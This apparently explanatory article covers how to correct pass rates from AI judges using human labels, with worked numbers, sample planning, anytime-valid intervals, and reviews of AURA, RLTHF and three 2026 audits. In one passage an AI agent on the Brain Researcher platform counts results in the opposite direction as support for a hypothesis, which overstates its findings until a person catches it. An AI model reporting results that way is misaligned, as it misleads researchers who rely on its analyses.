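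The two methods can disagree if a developer reuses the 400 labels for a new batch. Suppose only 20% of a weaker model's answers are good and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would pass 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 40% = 50% of them. The formula recovers the true 20%, while subtracting the old ten points gives 40%. But the error rates may change too, for instance if the new model's bad answers are more convincing, so a fresh random sample is safer.

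### How little the judge may add

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in the sampling. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 70% | 0.5 |
| 400 human labels alone | 60% | 2.4 |
| Formula with the judge's error rates | 60% | About 4 |
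| Simple subtraction | 60% | 2.3 |
| Best weighting | 60% | 2.1 |

The uncorrected figure is the most precise, but it is also the only one that is wrong. For the human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/400), or 2.4 points. With subtraction, the standard error depends instead on the variance of the differences between judge and labeller, which is 0.16 + 0.06 - 0.10² = 0.21. This is only slightly smaller than the variance of the human labels, 0.24, so the standard error falls only to 2.3 points. If the judge accepted half of the bad answers instead of 40%, the two variances would be about equal, and subtraction would be no more precise than using the human labels alone.

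The formula gives a less accurate estimate than the human labels alone. It doesn't directly use the finding that 240 of the 400 sampled answers were good, and dividing by 0.50 doubles any error in the numerator. It is therefore better suited to error rates measured on another batch than to a fresh random sample.

The best weighting treats the answers that the judge passed and failed as separate groups. In the sample, 77.1% of the passed answers and 20% of the failed ones are good. Applying these rates to the whole set gives 7,000 × 0.771 + 3,000 × 0.20, or about 6,000 good answers. This method helps when the sample is slightly unrepresentative. If the judge passed 73% of the sampled answers but 70% of the whole set, simple subtraction would lower the human estimate by three points. The best weighting would lower it by only 1.7, because this judge's verdicts predict the human labels imperfectly.

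Without the AI judge, reaching a standard error of 2.1 points would take about 550 human labels instead of 400. The 10,000 AI labels are therefore worth about 150 human ones. Having the AI judge label a million answers would hardly reduce the error further, because the uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels.

The gains were also small in a test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) combined 200 human-labelled cases with 5,000 labelled only by GPT-4o-mini to estimate how often one such system behaved as intended. This meant answering correctly when it had found the right documents and otherwise responding that it didn't know. The extra labels reduced the width of the 95% interval from 0.094 to 0.080 for this estimate, and from 0.125 to 0.115 for the share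 of correct answers. The average error of both estimates stayed almost the same.

An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the 5,000 AI labels narrowed the interval about as much as 75 more human labels would have for the first measure, and 35 for the second. The judge accepted 88% of correct answers and 43% of wrong ones, and about 30% of the answers were correct. From these rates, the best-weighting calculation predicts a gain of about 1.2 times, close to the 1.17 found for correct answers.

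The judge may have been better than these figures imply. For the "human" label, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer that crowdworkers had written, so a difference in capital letters or an extra "the" made it count as wrong. Some of the "wrong" answers that the judge accepted may therefore have been right.

### Planning the sample in advance

Kim proposes deciding on the number of human labels before the study begins. An AI judge first rates every item, then people rate a random subset, and the final estimate combines both sets of ratings. If the judge predicts human ratings badly, the estimate is less precise but still valid, because the researcher controls each item's chance of human review.

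For a simple average, Kim's formula can be written as

1/n\* = 1/N + (1/n - 1/N)(1 - R²),

where N is the number of AI ratings, n the number of human ratings, and n\* the number of human ratings that would be equally precise without a judge. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict.

Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.70. It needs 93 human ratings if it also has 400 AI ratings, or 65 if it has 2,000. However many items the judge rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 - R²) = 60 human ratings.

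To reach an R² of 0.70, a judge has to agree with people about 92% of the time, assuming that passes and fails are equally common and that it errs equally often in both directions. The judge in the opening example has an R² of 0.29, so a developer who wants the precision of 400 human labels still needs 289. Google's PaLM 2 judge, which matched people on 78% of summary pairs in Lee and colleagues' experiments, would have an R² of about 0.31 under the same assumptions.

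The plan also depends on a small pilot study to estimate R². If the pilot estimate is 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the 65 human ratings will give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low estimate.

Some kinds of items need more human ratings than others. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. In Kim's example, 500 items have an R² of 0.80 and another 500 have an R² of 0.30. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total.

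Kim contrasts this with a valid but badly divided design that needs 195. A fairer comparison is with a design that gives every item an equal chance of review, which needs about 101 by the same formula. Kim's own comparisons with equal-chance designs show savings of at most 12.9% when the judge's quality differs greatly between groups, and little more than 2% when it differs moderately.

### Stopping early without misleading yourself

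A developer who collects labels in batches may check the confidence interval after each batch and stop when it looks narrow enough. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size was chosen in advance. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95%, so the developer can check as often as they like and stop at any point.

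The method also directs human reviewers towards the items whose human labels are hardest to predict. It sets each item's chance of review using the AI verdicts and earlier human labels, and keeps that chance above zero. It then weights each human label in inverse proportion to the item's chance of review.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are easy to judge and 200 are difficult. People review 5% of the easy answers and find 38 of 40 good. They review 30% of the difficult ones and find 30 of 60 good. The plain average is 68%, which is too low because difficult answers are overrepresented in the sample. Each easy label stands for 20 answers and each difficult one for about 3.33, so the weighted total is 38 × 20 + 30 × 3.33 ≈ 860 good answers, or 86%.

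Gao and colleagues tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. It needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 0.10 wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. But being able to stop at any time requires many more labels than fixing the sample size in advance. With a fixed sample, an ordinary 95% interval would be that narrow after at most 385 random human labels, without an AI judge. A fixed sample is therefore the better choice for a developer who can commit to one. The new method makes more sense when answers keep arriving and someone has to monitor them continuously.

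### Selecting cases to correct individual verdicts

A developer may want to find and reverse the judge's wrong verdicts rather than estimate an overall rate. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this when the judge compares two answers. The method starts with a small set of comparisons that people have checked and trains a model to predict where the judge agrees with people. It extends the evidence to similar comparisons and sends uncertain ones for human review, then reverses the verdicts it classifies as wrong.

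On 2,949 coding comparisons, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched human preferences 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while four standard methods made the verdicts worse with 590 labels each. When Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, was the judge, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, although results varied by nearly ten points between runs.

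AURA's method of selecting cases explains little of its benefit. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method gained 3.33 points, compared with 2.80 with randomly chosen cases. In a version that left one part of the model untrained, random selection did better, with 66.1% agreement against 64.7%. Most of the benefit came from extending evidence to similar comparisons. Without that step, every version made the verdicts much worse.

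### Targeted labels for training data

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF) goes further in concentrating human work on likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, designed it to improve preference data before training:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it learned from. Pairs at the bottom are the most likely to have wrong labels.
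3. Software reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people label the next pairs up.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and from the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then starts again from the ranking.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with labelling randomly chosen pairs, the gain in accuracy per human label, with 6% of pairs labelled, was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on the summaries.

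The researchers also trained language models on the resulting data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

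No new labellers took part, however. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, after the researchers had trained a reward model on them and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that the original labels contain many mistakes and that a model trained on the reversed labels won more often than one trained on the originals. But the changes also made the labels easier for a reward model to learn, which favours a method built around reward models, so the savings could be smaller with real labellers.

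Targeted labels, like Argilla's sorted reading of UltraFeedback, can't show how accurate the full dataset is. The weighting that corrected the 68% in the earlier example can't be used here either, because RLTHF picks pairs by rank and most pairs have no chance of human review. Measuring the result therefore requires a separate random sample.

### How three 2026 papers checked their judges

Each of three papers from 2026 relied on AI judges and described a human audit of them, but the audits provide very different evidence.

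*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether 16 language models refuse to help with research misconduct. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents analyse brain scans. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) studies whether models admit that two documents contradict each other.

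| | SciIntBench | Brain Researcher | Hidden Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 200 responses from each of five kinds of request | Random 20% of results, 272 items | Checks aimed at calibration, cut-off answers and borderline labels |
| Blinding | Annotators worked independently; the audit description doesn't mention hiding the AI verdict | Review compared each item with the recorded AI verdict | Not a blinded study |
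| Reviewers | Three | Number not given in the audit description | Number not given in the audit description |
| Result | 90.8% agreement, kappa 0.857 | 96% agreement, kappa 0.94 | Five labels corrected in one set |

SciIntBench has the most informative audit. The five kinds of request are equally common in the full benchmark, so the sample needs no reweighting. The results by type also show a weakness that can't be seen in the overall figure. On requests that partly disguised the misconduct, the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the majority of annotators only 77.7% of the time (kappa 0.545). The annotators found these requests difficult too, and all three agreed on just 77.2% of them.

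These agreement rates aren't enough to correct the benchmark's results, because the correction depends on the direction of the errors. The judge recorded refusals for 45.4% of the partly disguised requests. That figure would be about 22 points off if every disagreement with the annotators went the same way, but correct if the errors balanced out. Publishing a two-by-two table for each kind of request, like the one at the start of this section, would let readers work out the correction.

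Brain Researcher's higher agreement doesn't show that its judges were better, because its reviewers started from the AI verdicts, and people tend to accept suggestions they see. Chen and colleagues list all 11 disagreements, so readers can see that the judge was too strict in nine of them.

The researchers also describe a more serious error, which a person found by reading the code and results. An AI agent had tested whether one group of brain connections differed more between patients and healthy people than another group did. The agent counted any statistically significant result as support, even when the difference went in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, so nearly every comparison seemed to support it. Under the correct rule, only 12 of 24 did. The platform's automated review had missed the error, and the researchers then added a check for it.

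Assefa and Cho say their checks are "not a formal blinded inter-annotator agreement study". In one set of 1,500 labels, they changed five because the judge's written explanation contradicted its label. That is only 0.3% of the set, but all five moved into a category that ended up with 71 items, so they make up 7% of it. Comparing labels with explanations misses cases where both are wrong in the same way, and these targeted checks don't provide an error rate for the 1,500 labels.

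### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction so far assumes the human label is correct. Kim acknowledges this assumption and says the method doesn't address unreliable or inconsistent raters.

Suppose that 60% of the 10,000 answers really are good, but labellers wrongly pass 10% of the bad ones. In the sample of 400, they label 240 good answers and 16 bad ones as good, or 64% of the sample. The correction then gives 64%, whichever method the developer uses. How reliable the judge appears, however, depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

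| | Labellers always right | Labellers' errors unrelated to the judge's | Judge also passes those 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with labellers | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Corrected rate | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| Standard error with best weighting | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

As with HealthBench's physicians, shared mistakes raise the judge's agreement with people, and here they also narrow the interval. In the last column, the 95% interval runs from 60.2% to 67.8%, which excludes the true rate of 60%. The interval from the human labels alone, 59.3% to 68.7%, includes it. More labels would narrow the interval around 64%, making it less likely to include the true rate.

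The 64% is the right figure for the share of answers these labellers would pass, but it is four points too high for the share that are factually correct or safe.

The opening formula can also correct for the labellers' mistakes if someone knows their error rates. They accept all the good answers and reject 90% of the bad ones, so the corrected rate is (0.64 + 0.90 - 1)/(1.00 + 0.90 - 1) = 60%. To measure those rates, a developer could have specialists recheck a random part of the 400 without seeing the first labels. The specialists' judgement would then replace the labellers' as the standard of truth, and any mistake the two groups share would remain.
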